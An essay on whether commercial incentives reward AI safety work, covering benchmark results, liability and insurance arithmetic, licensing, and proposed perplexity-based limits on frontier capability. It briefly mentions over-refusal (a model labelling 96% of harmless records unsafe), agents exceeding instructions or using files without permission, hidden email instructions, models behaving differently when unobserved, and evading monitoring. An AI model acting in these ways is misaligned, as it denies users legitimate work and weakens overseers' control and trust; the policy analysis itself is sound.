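A buyer who chooses a model by a single safety score could reward the wrong developer. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B did best of 18 models on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, perhaps partly because it lacked the skill to complete them. But on another test, it labeled 96% of harmless records unsafe. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of 21 models on that test's main score.

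Models that reason before answering had mixed safety results in *DeepSight* (2026). On a manipulation test where higher scores mean safer behavior, they averaged 11.6%, compared with about 30% for other models. But two of the reasoning models tied for first place on a deception test, and an earlier study found that reasoning models were the best at resisting attacks.

None of these studies directly tests whether safety work done for customers reduces catastrophic risk, but they suggest that demand for more capable models will not be enough to make those models safe.

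### Which safety work the market rewards

The table gives rough judgments of how well different kinds of safety work pay and how much they matter for catastrophic risk.

| Kind of work | Example | Commercial reward | Relevance to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Training a model to admit that it doesn't know | High | Low |
| Control of agents | Stopping an agent from using files without permission | High | High |
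| Protection against attackers | Making a model ignore instructions hidden in an email | High | Medium |
| Content rules | Blocking erotica for adults | Low or negative | Very low |
| Weapons screening | Blocking help with making a virus more contagious | Low | High |
| Tests for hidden aims | Checking whether a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching | Uncertain | High |
| Slower development | Pausing a training run until monitoring improves | Negative | High if competitors slow down too |

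Controlling agents is the best example of safety that customers want and that also reduces catastrophic risk. Customers notice when an agent exceeds its instructions, and they can refuse to use it. But their demands may not be enough, because a business needs an agent to behave well in the situations it meets at work, while preventing a catastrophe may depend on how it behaves in situations no customer has encountered.

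Weapons screening brings in little money, but it now costs little, at least at Anthropic, where it adds about 1% to computing use. A lab can therefore afford to do it out of conscience or concern for its reputation. Slower development is much harder to sustain because it can cost a lab billions of dollars in revenue and may help its competitors.

### Liability, insurance and licensing

One way to make up for the harm labs can't pay for is to charge them more for accidents they can pay for. Suppose a careless lab worth $1.75 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $20 trillion catastrophe. It could not pay for $18.25 trillion of the harm, an expected shortfall of $18.25 billion a year. If the same carelessness also gives the lab a 10% chance each year of a near miss, a penalty of $182.5 billion per near miss would cover that shortfall.

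But a court setting the penalty would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. A lab would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses. Anthropic searched its own records, found three incidents and disclosed them. It might have been less willing to look if each incident could have cost it a tenth of its value.

Compulsory insurance would add insurers' money to what a lab could pay for harm it caused. Labs are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily, because their owners don't want to pay premiums for losses they would not otherwise bear. If a lab worth $1.75 trillion insured itself against $20 trillion of harm, about 91% of the premium would cover harm beyond the lab's own worth.

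*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that requiring companies to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets can improve their decisions about dangerous activities, but can also keep out smaller companies whose work would benefit society. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can see their precautions, and less careful otherwise. The largest policies sold specifically for AI cover about $50 million, so for now a law could require companies to insure against ordinary accidents but not against a catastrophe.

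Licensing does not depend on what a lab can pay, because the regulator acts before any harm occurs. It could forbid a lab to train or release a model until the lab showed that its safeguards were adequate. But the regulator would need to know which safeguards are adequate, and Bengio and colleagues note that tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in use. Models also improve every month, while a major law usually takes years to pass and take effect.

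Outside evaluators working inside the labs could give a regulator better information. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place among a bank's staff. In his November essay, he proposes that US law require these evaluators, as well as risk assessments, testing, audits, and limits on how fast labs may use AI to improve AI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race Amodei wanted to slow, which is consistent with the criticism that a pause would favor the leader.

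### Agreed limits

Labs could also slow down together, so that each would lose less by delaying. Amodei proposed in September that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on how fast AI may advance. He warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, because such agreements could also keep prices high.

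OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that labs could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards each time. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen if a lab did not.

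OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model reads *N* tokens and gave the *i*-th one a probability of *p*<sub>i</sub> before seeing it, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid labs from going below a certain value. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested the measure a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

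Anthropic replied on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also published the company's figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but raised three problems with using loss as a limit. One is that the loss comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

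Labs could also change their loss figures by adjusting how they train or test a model. Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He recommends combining several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A perplexity limit might still slow progress considerably. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on an index from the research group Epoch, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the leading labs' models follow the same pattern, which is uncertain, a limit could slow progress by about half at most.

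Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a useful but incomplete measure of intelligence. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so a limit based on perplexity would have missed most of the progress in between. He also notes that scores are hard to compare across labs, which divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

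Whatever the measure, the agreement would need penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a lab could gain $10 billion by secretly exceeding the limit and had a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be at least $50 billion. If evaluators inside the lab raised that chance to 80%, a $12.5 billion penalty would be enough. Secret development abroad would be harder to detect, so Amodei's plan also calls for agreements with authoritarian governments, with attention to how each side could verify the other's compliance.
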